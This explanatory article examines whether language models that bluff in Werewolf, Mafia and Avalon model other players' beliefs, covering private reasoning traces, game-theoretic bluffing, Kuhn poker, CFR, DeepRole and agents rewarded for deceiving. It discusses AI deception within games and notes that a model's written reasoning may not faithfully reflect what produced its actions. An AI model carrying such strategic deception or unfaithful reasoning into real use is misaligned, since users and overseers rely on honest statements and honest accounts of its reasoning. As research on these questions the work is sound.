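# What language models write about other players' beliefs when they bluff in social deduction games

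## The games, the private reasoning and what would count as modeling a belief

A social deduction game is a party game in which players receive secret roles and then talk, accuse one another and vote. Usually a small group whose members know who the others are must stay hidden from a larger group, whose members know only their own roles and must find them. Werewolf and Mafia are the best-known versions and differ mainly in theme. Since 2023 researchers have had large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, play such games against each other and sometimes against people. Winning takes inference, persuasion and a good deal of deceit. The software that runs the game stores the true roles, so researchers can check players' claims about them.

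Many of these models write private reasoning before they speak. A model playing a werewolf may write that it wants the others to suspect somebody else, and then say something that could bring this about. Such text may be evidence that the model keeps track of what the other players believe. How strong the evidence is depends on where the text came from and on what should count as keeping track of a belief.

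### One game of Werewolf

The five-player version of Werewolf is small enough to follow every move. *Enhancing Consistency of Werewolf AI through Dialogue Summarization and Persona Information* (Tanaka, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules used in AIWolfDial, a contest for Werewolf-playing programs. There are two villagers, a seer on their side, a werewolf, and a "possessed", a human who wants the werewolf to win. No player knows another's role. At night the seer learns whether one player of their choice is a human or a werewolf (the possessed shows up as human). By day everyone talks and then votes, and whoever gets the most votes leaves the game. The werewolf then removes one more player. The village wins if it votes out the werewolf; otherwise the werewolf's side wins. Two players leave each day, so the game ends on Day 2 at the latest.

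Suppose Players 1 and 2 are villagers, Player 3 is the werewolf, Player 4 is the seer and Player 5 is the possessed. On Day 0 the players only exchange greetings. That night Player 4 checks Player 3 and learns that Player 3 is the werewolf. On Day 1 Player 4 claims to be the seer and announces the result. Sato, Ozaki and Yokoyama (2024), in *An Implementation of Werewolf Agent That does not Truly Trust LLMs*, note that the werewolf's side has no chance if only one player claims to be the seer and that player reports a correct result. So Player 3 claims to be the real seer and says that last night's check showed Player 4 to be the werewolf.

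The villagers now have two incompatible stories, and the rules give them no way to tell which is true. Player 5 correctly guesses which of the two is the werewolf and votes with Player 3. A confused villager also votes with Player 3, and those three votes out of five eliminate the seer. At night the werewolf removes Player 1. Two of the three players left on Day 2 want the werewolf to win, so Player 5's best move is to openly admit to being on the werewolf's side and ask the werewolf to join in voting against Player 2.

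Larger versions add roles and let the hidden side coordinate. *MINDGAMES* (2026) documents a 2025 competition for language-model agents that consisted of four games. One of them, Secret Mafia, has six players: two mafia members who know each other and confer at night, a doctor, a detective and two ordinary villagers.

### From the prompt to the public statement

A language model plays through text alone. A program moderates the game and sends each player only what that player is allowed to know. In the early seven-player set-up of *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games* (2023), only Player 4 receives the message assigning the seer's role and, later, the result of the night's check.

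Before each turn, the researchers' software assembles a prompt, the text that the model will continue. Tanaka, Kaneko and colleagues give their werewolf a task description with its role, a persona (a cheerful seventeen-year-old who plays soccer), the rules, a speaking strategy, summaries of earlier days and the current day's talk. The model picks the strategy from a list that the researchers wrote by hand, which includes steering votes toward other players and asking the seer why they chose to check a particular player.

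Newer systems add a private field. Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What to Say*, built such a system for the same contest. Whenever somebody speaks, or after ten seconds of silence, the model writes one quick reaction and three deliberate "inner thoughts" of at most 25 words each. Another call to the model scores each thought from 1 to 5 for how strongly the player would want to voice it now. The scoring criteria include whether the thought would influence others' beliefs and whether voicing it would raise suspicion. If the floor is open and the best deliberate thought scores at least 4.0, a final call turns it into a chat message, with instructions never to describe the thought itself. At the vote, the model returns a private "reason" and a public "message", and only the reason may draw on the player's true role.

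The trace is the private text, and the public statement is the text the other players receive. *MINDGAMES* reports that mafia players in the competition sometimes gave away their teammates because reasoning leaked into their public statements, and that several teams solved this with software that passes on only the public statement.

The model writes a trace of this kind because the format includes a place for it, and the designers' wording affects what it writes there. Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues permit deception in the deliberate thoughts when the role calls for it. They forbid the model to infer anyone's hidden role, motive or plan in the quick reactions, so the absence of talk about other minds there is not evidence that the model ignores them. For the possessed, they also store a guideline to claim the seer's role falsely and give it a weight of one million, so that the memory search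 nearly always returns it. When that player "thinks" of posing as the seer, the plan therefore comes from the designers.

Developers train reasoning models further to write out their reasoning about a task before they answer, whether or not the prompt has a field for it (Keller and Eisenmann 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). If such a model brings up the villagers' doubts unasked, a field in the prompt can't be the explanation. But this training typically rewards the final answer, so it encourages useful reasoning and gives the reasoning no particular reason to be an honest account of how the model reached that answer. A model can also produce both kinds of reasoning, first in the way it was trained to and then in the prompt's field. Readers can't assume that either kind is faithful, meaning that it states the considerations that in fact produced the action.

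Longer reasoning also does not mean more attention to other minds. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison in which accuracy on questions about mental states tended to fall as the reasoning grew longer. A method that made the model list several hypotheses about what a person believes, and reweigh them against what the person did, gave better results with shorter traces.

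### What a bluff is made of

A bluff is a statement or move meant to make others misjudge the player's role or, in card games, the player's hand. A lie is a statement the speaker believes is false. Equivocation misleads through vague or evasive speech without asserting anything false. Player 3's claim to be the seer is a bluff that uses a lie. If Player 3 had only asked, "Would a real seer speak up this early?", it would have been the same bluff, made by equivocation instead. A werewolf can also bluff without speaking, by voting with the majority.

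So counting false statements is a poor way to count bluffs, because it misses equivocation and includes a villager's sincere but mistaken accusations. This matters somewhat in practice, since several teams in the *MINDGAMES* competition found their models reluctant to lie outright as mafia. The competition report attributes this reluctance to training that favors truthfulness.

A first-order belief is what a player thinks about the facts, such as Player 1 thinking that Player 3 is the werewolf. A second-order belief is what a player thinks another player believes, such as Player 3 thinking that Player 1 trusts Player 4. Psychologists count differently, which causes confusion. In their standard false-belief test, a child watches a character put an object away, watches somebody move it while the character is out, and says where the character will look. Psychologists call this a first-order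 test because they count from the character's belief, but a child who passes holds a belief about that belief, which is second-order by the definition used here.

Suppose that just before the counter-claim on Day 1, Player 3's trace contains the sentence "If I claim to be the seer, the villagers will doubt Player 4." That sentence combines three different things.

The goal is to survive the vote by turning suspicion on Player 4. The sentence does not state this goal, but a role prompt telling the model it is the werewolf already supplies most of it. The attributed belief is that the villagers currently trust Player 4, or at least do not yet doubt Player 4. Only the word "will" hints at this belief. The predicted effect, which is the only part stated explicitly, is that this trust will drop after the claim. Each part can fail separately. Player 1 may have distrusted Player 4 all along, in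 which case the goal makes sense but the attribution is wrong. Or the attribution may be right and the prediction wrong, because a clumsy counter-claim makes the villagers trust Player 4 more.

The sentence may also not attribute a belief to anyone. "A counter-claim discredits the seer" is common Werewolf advice, and a model could repeat it with "the villagers" as filler, without separately estimating what Player 1 and Player 2 think. A reader can't tell from the wording alone whether the model is doing this or attributing a belief.

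### Four tests

A stronger verdict needs more than the sentence. Four tests, from cheap to demanding, mark out what further evidence could show:

1. Attribution: the trace assigns a definite belief to a particular player.
2. Accuracy: that player does hold the belief.
3. Control: when the attributed belief changes and all else stays the same, the action changes where it should.
4. Transfer: the skill carries over to incentives that the model is unlikely to have met before.

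The invented sentence narrowly fails on attribution, since "the villagers" are two people who may disagree. "Player 1 believes Player 4 because Player 4 spoke first" would pass. But passing is easy, because any prompt that asks the model what each player thinks will get an answer for each player.

Answers about roles can be checked against the true roles, but there is no known truth for what a player believes. *MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) instead scores answers about what another player thinks against what that player reports at the same moment. After every public statement, the software puts structured questions about roles and beliefs to copies of the players' conversations, so the questions never enter the game itself. The belief scores therefore compare one model's report with another's, and Karpov et al. warn that such reports may not reflect the computation inside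 the model. A correct answer also may not require tracking individual players. If four players have just accused Player 3, that player can correctly answer "the others suspect me" without considering what each of them thinks. Accuracy is therefore most informative when the players disagree among themselves.

For the control test, let p be Player 3's estimate of the probability that the villagers trust Player 4. Suppose a bare denial saves the werewolf 10% of the time if the villagers trust Player 4 and 70% of the time if they do not, while a counter-claim, which draws scrutiny either way, saves it 50% of the time. The denial then succeeds with probability 0.1p + 0.7(1 − p), or 0.7 − 0.6p. The counter-claim is therefore the best response, the action with the highest expected payoff given the belief, whenever p is above one third. A player whose beliefs steer its bluffs should switch from the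 denial to the counter-claim when p rises above that point.

Editing the trace to lower p from 0.9 to 0.5 should therefore leave the action unchanged, but an experimenter would be wrong to conclude from this that the belief has no effect. Lowering p to 0.1 should change the action. A player that counter-claims whenever somebody accuses it acts like a careful reasoner when p is above one third, but it keeps counter-claiming when p is below one third and a careful reasoner would stop.

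Transfer matters because models are trained on a great deal of text about games and psychology experiments. Keller and Eisenmann recount a well-known case from 2023, in which Tomer Ullman altered a classic story about a person who finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. When he made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5, which had answered the original correctly, still failed to recognize that the person's belief would be different. Later work showed that many such errors arose because the model had not inferred that people can see through transparent bags, and stating this explicitly fixed many of them. A model can therefore fail to transfer because it lacks knowledge about the world, without any fault in how it represents beliefs.

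In Werewolf, a test could change the werewolf's goal by promising it a bonus for being the first player voted out. A werewolf that understands suspicion would then try to attract it, while one that deflects suspicion out of habit would keep doing so. A test can also change how a player influences beliefs. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) describes a test in which a model must get other characters to hold particular beliefs without talking to them, by sending them into different rooms so that they see some events and miss others.

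A trace can attribute beliefs to the other players accurately and still be only commentary, with no influence on the model's next move. A model might also act strictly on what it thinks the other players believe and be wrong about it, which would still count as modeling beliefs, though poorly.

### Does a bluff need a model of another mind?

Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to track what others believe, want and intend. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner, who introduced the false-belief test in 1983, held that deceit requires this ability because a deceiver must conceive of the other person's wrong belief and make creating that belief a sub-goal of the plan. Keller and Eisenmann apply this argument to language models, reasoning that an agent must understand that others can hold false beliefs in order to induce one intentionally. They cite an experiment in which a burglar asks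 where an expensive item is. GPT-4 consistently suggested pointing to another room, while an older GPT-3 model failed at even simple deceptions.

The word "intentionally" matters a great deal here, as the werewolf agent built by Sato and colleagues shows. When a seer exposed an unmodified language model as the werewolf, the model only denied it. Their own agent used a language model to extract from the chat who had claimed what, then applied a fixed rule. If a lone seer had correctly named it as the werewolf, it printed a prewritten counter-claim. Ten volunteers rated how deceptive the replies were on a scale from 1 to 5, and the unmodified model averaged 1.95 while the template averaged 4.00. The study is small, with only two test situations, but the gap is wide, and the more deceptive replies came from the part of the system that doesn't represent anyone's beliefs. The programmers did model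 beliefs when they wrote the rule, and one could likewise say that a language model trained on records of human play relies on modeling done by the people who wrote them.

The opposite view starts from the fact that a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. In Werewolf transcripts, an accusation is often followed by a counter-claim and some expression of doubt, and predicting that text is enough to produce the behavior. Keller and Eisenmann argue that a simple training objective does not imply a simple mechanism. They point out that evolution selects for survival and reproduction, and it has produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds. Similarly, a model that must predict Player 1's next remark might well do better by tracking what Player 1 has heard. Only experiments on particular models can show whether they do this, because the training objective is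 compatible with either answer.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, distinguish literal from functional theory of mind. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what another agent will do (or believes, or intends), and they measure it by how far the predictions are from the facts. Functional theory of mind is the ability to respond rationally to that agent. They measure it by regret, which is the reward the best possible response would have earned minus the reward the model earned, added up over all rounds.

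The example is 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always plays the same move. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the partner always plays Rock, the best response is always Paper. Mixing the three moves evenly is the game's equilibrium strategy, but it averages zero against any opponent, so here it gives up about one point per round. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 predicted the partner's move correctly 96.8% of the time, yet its regret, the gap between its score and the best possible score, was 0.97 points per round. If it had acted on its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.05.

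To test whether the model had failed to connect a prediction made in one place with a choice made in another, the researchers gave the newer Llama 3 the partner's actual next move in the prompt. Its regret was still 0.24 per round, against 0.08 for a simple learning program that started out knowing neither the payoffs nor the partner. A small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern. It played almost perfectly, with a regret of 0.07, even though only 64% of its predictions were right, but it played badly once the partner's moves began to depend on its own. These are open models from 2023 to early 2025, so their scores are out of date, but the results still show that neither good prediction nor good play guarantees the other. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites a related result, in which models identified mental states reliably but were much worse at predicting the behavior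 that follows from them.

A sentence in a trace about what the villagers believe is a literal performance, and the counter-claim that follows is a functional one. People normally connect the two, so a human player's remark about the villagers is decent evidence of how that player will act. Riemer and colleagues argue that we shouldn't assume language models make the same connection.

However, they do not treat functional skill as proof that an agent models other minds, and they are largely indifferent to whether it does. They note that an agent can predict perfectly by relying on a variable that merely correlates with what the other agent is considering. In Werewolf, one such variable is who was accused last. That player is very often the one the villagers suspect most, so a werewolf that always joins the latest accusation will seem to know what the villagers think until it plays a game in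 which nobody believed the accuser.

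## How an equilibrium produces bluffs without stated reasons

A werewolf can bluff at a sensible rate without any cue to what the villagers are thinking, as long as it knows the rules and what each side stands to win or lose. Game theorists were computing such bluffs in the 1940s. Their results are probabilities with no reasons attached, which makes them a useful comparison for the reasons that language models write down.

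### A bluff worked out from payoffs

In a game invented for illustration, a speaker addresses the villagers. The speaker is equally likely to be a werewolf posing as a seer or a real seer who has found a werewolf. A seer always makes a true accusation. A werewolf makes a false accusation with probability q and otherwise stays silent. The villagers either follow an accusation or ignore it. They gain 1 by following a true accusation, lose 2 by following a false one and get 0 by ignoring either. The werewolf gains 1 if they follow its accusation, loses 1 if they ignore it and gets 0 if it stays silent.

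In 100 games, about 50 seers and 50q werewolves make accusations, so the probability t that an accusation is true is 50/(50 + 50q), or 1/(1 + q). Following an accusation is worth t − 2(1 − t), or 3t − 2, on average. This is zero when t is 2/3, so villagers then have no preference between following the accusation and ignoring it. Setting 1/(1 + q) equal to 2/3 gives q = 1/2.

The only stable rate is for the werewolf to bluff half the time, which leaves the villagers indifferent between following and ignoring an accusation. If the werewolf bluffed less often, the villagers would do best to follow every accusation, and then the werewolf would gain by always bluffing. If it bluffed more often, they would do best to ignore every accusation, and then it would gain by keeping quiet.

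The villagers have to mix too. If they follow an accusation with probability f, a bluff earns the werewolf f − (1 − f), or 2f − 1. Silence earns 0, so the werewolf is indifferent when f is 1/2. In equilibrium, the werewolf bluffs half the time and the villagers follow half of all accusations. If the werewolf never bluffed, the villagers would gain 1/2 per game on average. When it bluffs half the time, they gain nothing, so the bluffs eliminate the whole value of the seer's information.

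In equilibrium, each side's rate has to keep the other side indifferent, so the other side's payoffs determine it. If the villagers lose 4 instead of 2 for a wrong vote, they need t to be at least 4/5 before they follow an accusation, and q falls to 1/4 even though the werewolf's payoffs are the same as before. If the villagers still lose 2 but the werewolf loses 3 instead of 1 when they ignore its bluff, it lies exactly as often as before, and the villagers follow three quarters of accusations instead of half.

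### What "belief" means in this calculation

Game theorists would call the 2/3 the villagers' belief that the speaker is a seer. They mean a probability that follows from Bayes' rule:

P(seer given accusation) = P(accusation given seer) × P(seer) / P(accusation)

Here that is 1 × 1/2, divided by 1/2 + q/2. The calculation uses q, so it assumes that the villagers know how often werewolves bluff. Equilibrium theory assumes throughout that players know each other's strategies, though not each other's roles or cards. Second-order beliefs then need no separate method, because a werewolf who knows that the villagers know q can use the same formula to compute what they will conclude from an accusation.

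In the earlier example, Player 3, a werewolf choosing between a denial and a counter-claim, estimated how far these particular villagers trusted the seer, and the best response depended on that estimate, p. The equilibrium bluffer has no such estimate. If the villagers are gullible and follow 80% of accusations, each bluff gains 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, and the best response is to bluff every time. If they are suspicious and follow only 20%, each bluff loses 0.6 on average, and the best response is to stay silent, which scores 0. The equilibrium player bluffs half the time in both cases, so it averages 0.3 against the gullible villagers and −0.3 against the suspicious ones. It fails the control test because its rate of bluffing stays the same whatever this opponent believes.

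Whoever solved the game had to work out how villagers would interpret an accusation at every possible value of q. But a player using the solution needs only the number 1/2 and a coin, just as Sato and colleagues' werewolf agent needed only its template.

### The bluffs in Kuhn poker

As the suspicious villagers show, a player in the invented game can lose by sticking to the equilibrium. But in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent.

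Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950, is the standard small example. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each of the two players puts one chip in the pot and takes a card. The first player checks (adds nothing) or bets one chip. If the first player checks, the second can check or bet. A player who faces a bet either calls by matching it or folds and gives up the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

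A jack can never win a showdown, so a bet with a jack is a bluff. Suppose the first player checks with a queen and the second player bets. The second player is equally likely to have been dealt a jack or a king, always bets the king, and bets the jack with probability b. Calling loses one more chip against a king and wins the three chips already in the pot against a jack. In equilibrium the call breaks even, which requires 3b = 1, so the second player bluffs with one jack in three.

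*AlphaExploitem* (2026), which describes a poker program that learns to exploit weak opponents, lists the full solution for use as a reference opponent. The first player bets a jack with probability α and a king with probability 3α, where α can be any number from 0 to 1/3, and never bets a queen. There are again three real bets for each bluff. After checking and facing a bet, the first player folds a jack, calls with a king and calls with a queen with probability 1/3 + α. The second player, facing a bet, folds a jack, calls with a king and calls with a third of queens. After a check, the second player bets every king, a third of jacks and no queens. The first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average because they have to act first. According to *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021), the game has no other equilibria.

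Because α can be chosen freely, the theory does not determine whether the first player should bluff at all. A player who bluffs with a third of their jacks and one who never bluffs both lose an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand against a perfect opponent. The player who never bluffs also checks every king, which hides strength instead of weakness and tempts the opponent to bet. The solution gives a probability of betting for each card, and observers call a bet with the jack a bluff.

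### Counterfactual regret minimization

Larger games have far too many situations for this kind of algebra, so the usual tool is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which finds an equilibrium by having strategies play against each other and correcting them. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) traces CFR's central idea to regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in 2000. In regret matching, a player keeps a running total of how much better each alternative would have done, then chooses future actions in proportion to those totals.

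CFR applies this separately to every information set, meaning a situation as one player sees it. In Kuhn poker, "I have a queen, I checked and my opponent bet" is one information set, because the player can't tell whether the opponent holds a jack or a king. The procedure, which *Heads-up limit hold'em poker is solved*, a presentation on the poker result of that name, outlines briefly, runs as follows:

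1. Start with some strategy for each player, for example equal probabilities for all actions.
2. At each information set, work out what the current mix of actions earns and what each single action would earn if everything else stayed the same.
3. Weight these values by the probability that chance and the other players bring the game to this point, leaving out the player's own choices on the way. This step makes the values "counterfactual": they apply as if the player had been trying to get there.
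4. Subtract the value of the current mix from the value of each action, and add the difference to that action's running total. The total is the action's regret.
5. In the next round, play each action in proportion to its regret if that is positive, and not at all if it is negative. If no regret is positive, mix evenly.
6. Repeat many times, and take the average of all the strategies along the way.

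In the accusation game, suppose that in the first round the villagers follow 80% of accusations and the werewolf bluffs half the time. A bluff would earn 0.6, silence 0 and the current mix 0.3. The regret is therefore 0.3 for bluffing and −0.3 for silence, so the werewolf bluffs every time in the next round. The villagers then build up regret for not ignoring accusations. Once they ignore more than half of them, the werewolf's regret starts to shift toward silence. Both strategies keep changing, but over many rounds the werewolf's average rate of bluffing and the villagers' average rate of following accusations each settle at one half.

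*Learning in extensive form games* (Lisý, 2017) states the theorem behind this for two-player zero-sum games. If each player's average regret is below a small number ε, the average strategies are within 2ε of an equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain more than 2ε by changing strategy. The accusation game isn't zero-sum, but the differences between each side's options are proportional to those in a zero-sum game, so the averages still converge. In 2015 a University of Alberta team used a version of CFR to essentially solve two-player limit Texas hold'em, which made it the first competitively played card game of its kind to be essentially solved.

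No step in the procedure refers to deception or an opponent's mind. The final strategy includes bluffs because betting with a bad card had positive regret at some information sets.

### DeepRole: regret plus deduction in Avalon

Poker players hide only their cards, but in Avalon, a social deduction game without eliminations, players also act in secret. The five-player version has three members of the Resistance and two spies, who know each other's roles. One Resistance member, Merlin, also knows who the spies are. In each round a player proposes a team of two or three for a mission, and everybody votes on it openly. If the majority approves, the team's members secretly choose success or failure. Only spies can choose failure, and the mission fails if even one does. Everyone learns how many team members chose failure, but not which ones. The spies win if three missions fail. If three succeed,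 the Resistance wins unless a spy with the role of Assassin can then identify Merlin. So Merlin has to help the Resistance without seeming to know who the spies are.

In *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) adapted CFR to Avalon in a program named DeepRole. They estimate that the game has at least 10^56 information sets, far too many to visit, so DeepRole searches only a few steps ahead and uses neural networks to estimate who will win from there. The researchers trained 45 networks for different stages of the game, working backward from the last stage. They used situations that CFR had already solved and no records of human play.

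DeepRole also keeps a probability for each of the 60 ways to assign the roles (ten possible pairs of spies, three choices of Merlin and two of Assassin). After each public event, it multiplies the prior probability of each assignment by the probability that each player would have acted this way under that assignment. Then it sets to zero every assignment that the events rule out. This last step corrects an error that arises because this form of CFR computes the players' probabilities one at a time. If Players 1 and 2 go on a mission and it fails, at least one of them must be a spy, because two Resistance members would both have chosen success. But CFR can still give weight to an assignment in which both belong to the Resistance. The weakest version of the agent lacked both this deduction step and a network layer that computes the chances of winning.

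The 60 probabilities are what an outside observer who knew everybody's strategy would infer. Adding what a player privately knows gives that player's belief. DeepRole can therefore compute how its vote will look to the others, but only by assuming that they all play the strategy it computed for them, which is wrong when the others are people. Even so, in games with four humans, DeepRole's belief quickly settled on the real spies when three missions succeeded, though it often had not done so when three missions failed.

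Serrino and colleagues put DeepRole on a website for Avalon players and collected 2,189 games that mixed humans and agents. The humans knew which players were agents and could chat, but DeepRole neither wrote nor read messages. In a group with four humans, a DeepRole player won 60.0% of games and a fifth human won 48.1%. In a group with four DeepRole agents, a fifth agent won 46.9% and a human won 38.8%.

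The evidence on bluffing is weaker. As a spy among four humans, DeepRole won 67.4% of its games, compared with 59.7% for a human spy, but it played only 43 such games and the gap is about one standard error. The comparison among four DeepRole agents is larger and clearer, with a DeepRole spy winning 65.6% and a human spy 57.8%. But the human spy in that group can't persuade the other players, because DeepRole agents ignore the chat.

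DeepRole deceives only through its votes, proposals and mission choices. Serrino and colleagues give an example of DeepRole cooperating with a human, who grew exasperated because a teammate kept voting against teams that clearly contained no spies. The teammate turned out to be Merlin, who they write was "purposefully rejecting missions to seem ignorant". A language model in the same position might have written down that purpose before voting. DeepRole has probabilities for the roles, estimates of who will win and a regret for each vote, but no part of it represents that purpose. Presumably, a Merlin who approved every spy-free team would lose to the Assassin more often in self-play, so the regrets came to favor rejecting some of those teams.

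### Exact solutions for up to six players

DeepRole plays well, but with more than two players CFR has no guarantee of reaching an equilibrium. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) begins by defining a more suitable kind of equilibrium. The ordinary kind requires only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone, so a whole team can be stuck with a poor plan that no member can improve without the others. A *hidden-role equilibrium* is instead the joint plan that does best for the uninformed team when the informed team knows the plan and makes its best joint reply.

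The order in which the two sides fix their plans matters a great deal. If the spies had to go first, the Resistance could agree on a long random password and have everybody say it at the start. The spies wouldn't know it, so the Resistance would identify them and win. In the definition, the spies know the Resistance's plan, including what its members are supposed to say, so they can imitate a loyal player.

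Carminati and colleagues then show how to compute such equilibria efficiently, given some strong assumptions. The spies must be a minority and act as if a single player controlled them. Each pair of players must also have a private channel, where others can see that a message was sent but can't read it. Suppose the Resistance had a trusted mediator who collected everyone's information and told everyone what to do. The spies could lie to the mediator, but only by sending reports that a loyal player might have sent, since anything else would expose them. This leaves a zero-sum game between the mediator and the spies, which existing methods can solve. Avalon has no such mediator, but cryptographic protocols let an honest majority with private channels do the mediator's calculation together without revealing their secrets.

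The assumption of a single controller turns out to be harmless in Avalon with up to six players, because the spies already know each other's roles. The solutions give the Resistance's exact chance of winning when both sides play optimally:

| Special roles | Five players | Six players |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3/10 | 1/3 |
| Merlin | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Merlin and Mordred | 731/1782 (about 0.41) | 6543/12464 (about 0.52) |
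| Merlin and two Mordreds | 5/18 (about 0.28) | 99/340 (about 0.29) |
| Merlin, Mordred, Percival and Morgana | 67/120 (about 0.56) | too large to solve |

Mordred is a spy whom Merlin can't see. Percival is a Resistance member who knows that two particular players are Merlin and the spy Morgana, but not which is which.

In the exact solution for five players with Merlin as the only special Resistance role, the Resistance always completes three missions. The spies win only by guessing which of its three members is Merlin, so the Resistance wins two thirds of the time. DeepRole played this version without any talk, and when all five players were DeepRole agents, the Resistance won 34.4% of the time. The missing private channels must explain part of that gap, and imperfect play may explain the rest. A computed strategy for a social deduction game therefore depends heavily on how the players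 are allowed to communicate.

Carminati and colleagues work through the version with two Mordreds by hand. Merlin sees no spies in this version and so knows nothing useful. The analysis reduces to three missions of three players, of which the Resistance has to win one. If one player, A, privately claims to the mediator to be Merlin, the mediator sends A and B with a different third player on each mission. Six possible loyal trios include A, so there is a 1/2 chance that one of the three teams is entirely loyal. If the first mission succeeds (a chance of 1/6), the spies must guess among three players, and Merlin survives with probability 2/3. If a later one succeeds (a chance of 1/3), the spies know that Merlin is A or B, and Merlin survives with probability 1/2. The Resistance therefore wins with probability 1/9 + 1/6 = 5/18.

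In this version, the spies deceive best by reporting whatever an ordinary Resistance member would report, which means not claiming to be Merlin, and waiting for the chance to make a mission fail. Most of the other solutions are much harder to describe. Carminati and colleagues take fractions like 731/1782 as a hint that people would find the strategies inscrutable. They also expect optimal play to involve messages that look nothing like ordinary language.

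### Why full Werewolf has no agreed solution

People in a Werewolf game talk in front of everybody and can't run cryptographic protocols in their heads. The method above doesn't apply without private channels, and Carminati and colleagues prove that computing the value of such games is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist. They leave open whether the value can be computed in finite time at all when all talk is public. Some restricted forms of the game have been solved. For example, they credit Braverman, Etesami and Mossel with an optimal strategy for Mafia in 2006, but that strategy is specific to one version of the rules.

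Even in a tiny game with three players, one player's choice among equilibrium strategies can change what the others win. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, solved a version of Kuhn poker with three players and four cards, and found infinitely many equilibria. In all of them the second player loses an average of 1/48 of a chip per hand. This player can choose how often to bluff with the two weakest cards, up to a quarter of the time in the simplest case, and bluffing more often moves money from the first player to the third. If the second player never bluffs, the first player loses 1/48 and the third wins 1/24. At the maximum bluffing rate, the first player loses 1/32 and the third wins 5/96. The second player's own payoff stays the same, so it gives no reason to prefer one rate to another.

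In a two-player zero-sum game, players can take their strategies from different equilibria and still be in equilibrium, but with three players they may not be. Szafron and colleagues give a combination in which each player follows a strategy from some equilibrium, yet the second player does worse than in any of those equilibria. Advising players to play an equilibrium strategy is therefore incomplete unless they have all settled on the same equilibrium. Researchers are still working on games of this size. *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) studies three-player Kuhn poker and notes that its equilibria are not trivial to derive.

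Speech adds a problem because messages have no built-in meaning in game theory, as Aristi Reina, Issleib and von Stengel (2026) point out in *Machine Learning in a Social Deduction Game*. They give the example of Temple of Terror, a card game in which players declare how many gold and fire cards they hold, and may lie. If everybody swapped the words "gold" and "fire", any equilibrium would remain an equilibrium. In Werewolf, real seers could announce themselves by saying "I am an ordinary villager", as long as everyone read it that way. The theory can be used to work out how much the villagers should learn from a message, but not which sentences mislead. Language models learn the usual meanings of words from human text.

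The practical answer is to limit what players can say. Aristi Reina and colleagues built a program for Temple of Terror that learns by a variant of CFR and chooses among seven ways of declaring its cards, such as telling the truth, hiding its gold cards or saying nothing. They hoped that the larger team, which gains from sharing information, would learn to be truthful by itself. It did not, and the program did better when they made that team always tell the truth. The result was still far from an equilibrium. Against opponents trained to exploit it, the program won only 31.4% of games on the smaller team and 25.7% on the larger one. (Other researchers have trained language models with game-theoretic methods.)

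### An agent with an explicit model of what others believe

Equilibrium methods account for opponents' beliefs when calculating a strategy, but the finished strategy contains only the probability of each action. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, instead rewarded an agent for misleading others, using its own predictions of what they believed about it.

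Their agents have no language. They are soldiers that move and shoot on a grid, and each sees only a few squares around itself. In the main scenario, four blue soldiers know where a general is and have to drag him to the edge of the map. One red soldier must find the general and shoot him, and one green soldier collects wood. Only red can see which team a visible soldier belongs to.

Whether an action gives red away depends on what blue knows. Shooting toward the general looks very suspicious to a blue soldier who knows that red can see him. To a blue soldier who doesn't know that the general is there, it could mean anything. The red agent therefore predicts what a blue soldier thinks red has seen, and what that soldier would expect a red, a green or a blue player to do in that position. From these predictions it estimates a ratio:

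ρ = probability of the action if the player is red / average probability of the action over all roles

The average weights each role by the probability that red thinks the observer assigns to it. By Bayes' rule, an action would multiply the observer's belief that the player is red by ρ. During training, the agent receives a bonus of −log ρ on top of the game's own rewards. Suppose a red player would take some action 60% of the time and the average over all roles is 30%. Then ρ is 2, the action doubles the observer's suspicion, and the agent receives a penalty of about 0.69. An action that halves the suspicion earns a bonus of the same size. If the observer is already certain that the player is red, ρ is 1 and pretending earns no bonus.

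This is a second-order belief in the sense used here, and the researchers could check it because they trained the predictions against what the other agents actually predicted. The bonus also worked to some extent. Blue players gave the true roles an average probability of 0.617 when facing red agents trained with the bonus, compared with 0.707 when facing red agents trained without it. Counting how many players each team has would give 0.659, so blue seems to have done worse than if it had watched nothing. However, the margin of error on the 0.617 is 0.08, and each condition had only four training runs.

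Red's more successful deception did little to improve its results. A win was worth 10 points and a loss −10, and red's average score rose only from −8.71 to −7.21, a difference that appeared late in training. Red agents without the bonus did not learn to deceive at all. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception was either less valuable in this scenario than they had expected or too hard to discover through ordinary rewards. The green soldier, which got no bonus, did become more deceptive over time. The researchers suspect that red had learned to pass as green, so green had to avoid looking green to escape blue's attacks.

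An equilibrium bluffer misleads only as often as the payoffs justify. The red agent earned a bonus for every misleading act, even one that didn't help it win, so the researchers kept the bonus small. They also put the belief predictions in a separate module that is needed only to compute the bonus. They discard this module after training, so the finished agent plays without explicitly predicting what the other soldiers believe.

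## What the traces say: reasoning and speech recorded during play

The red soldier's predictions about blue's beliefs were numbers that its designers could check. Language models write sentences instead, and early experiments kept only those that the other players heard.

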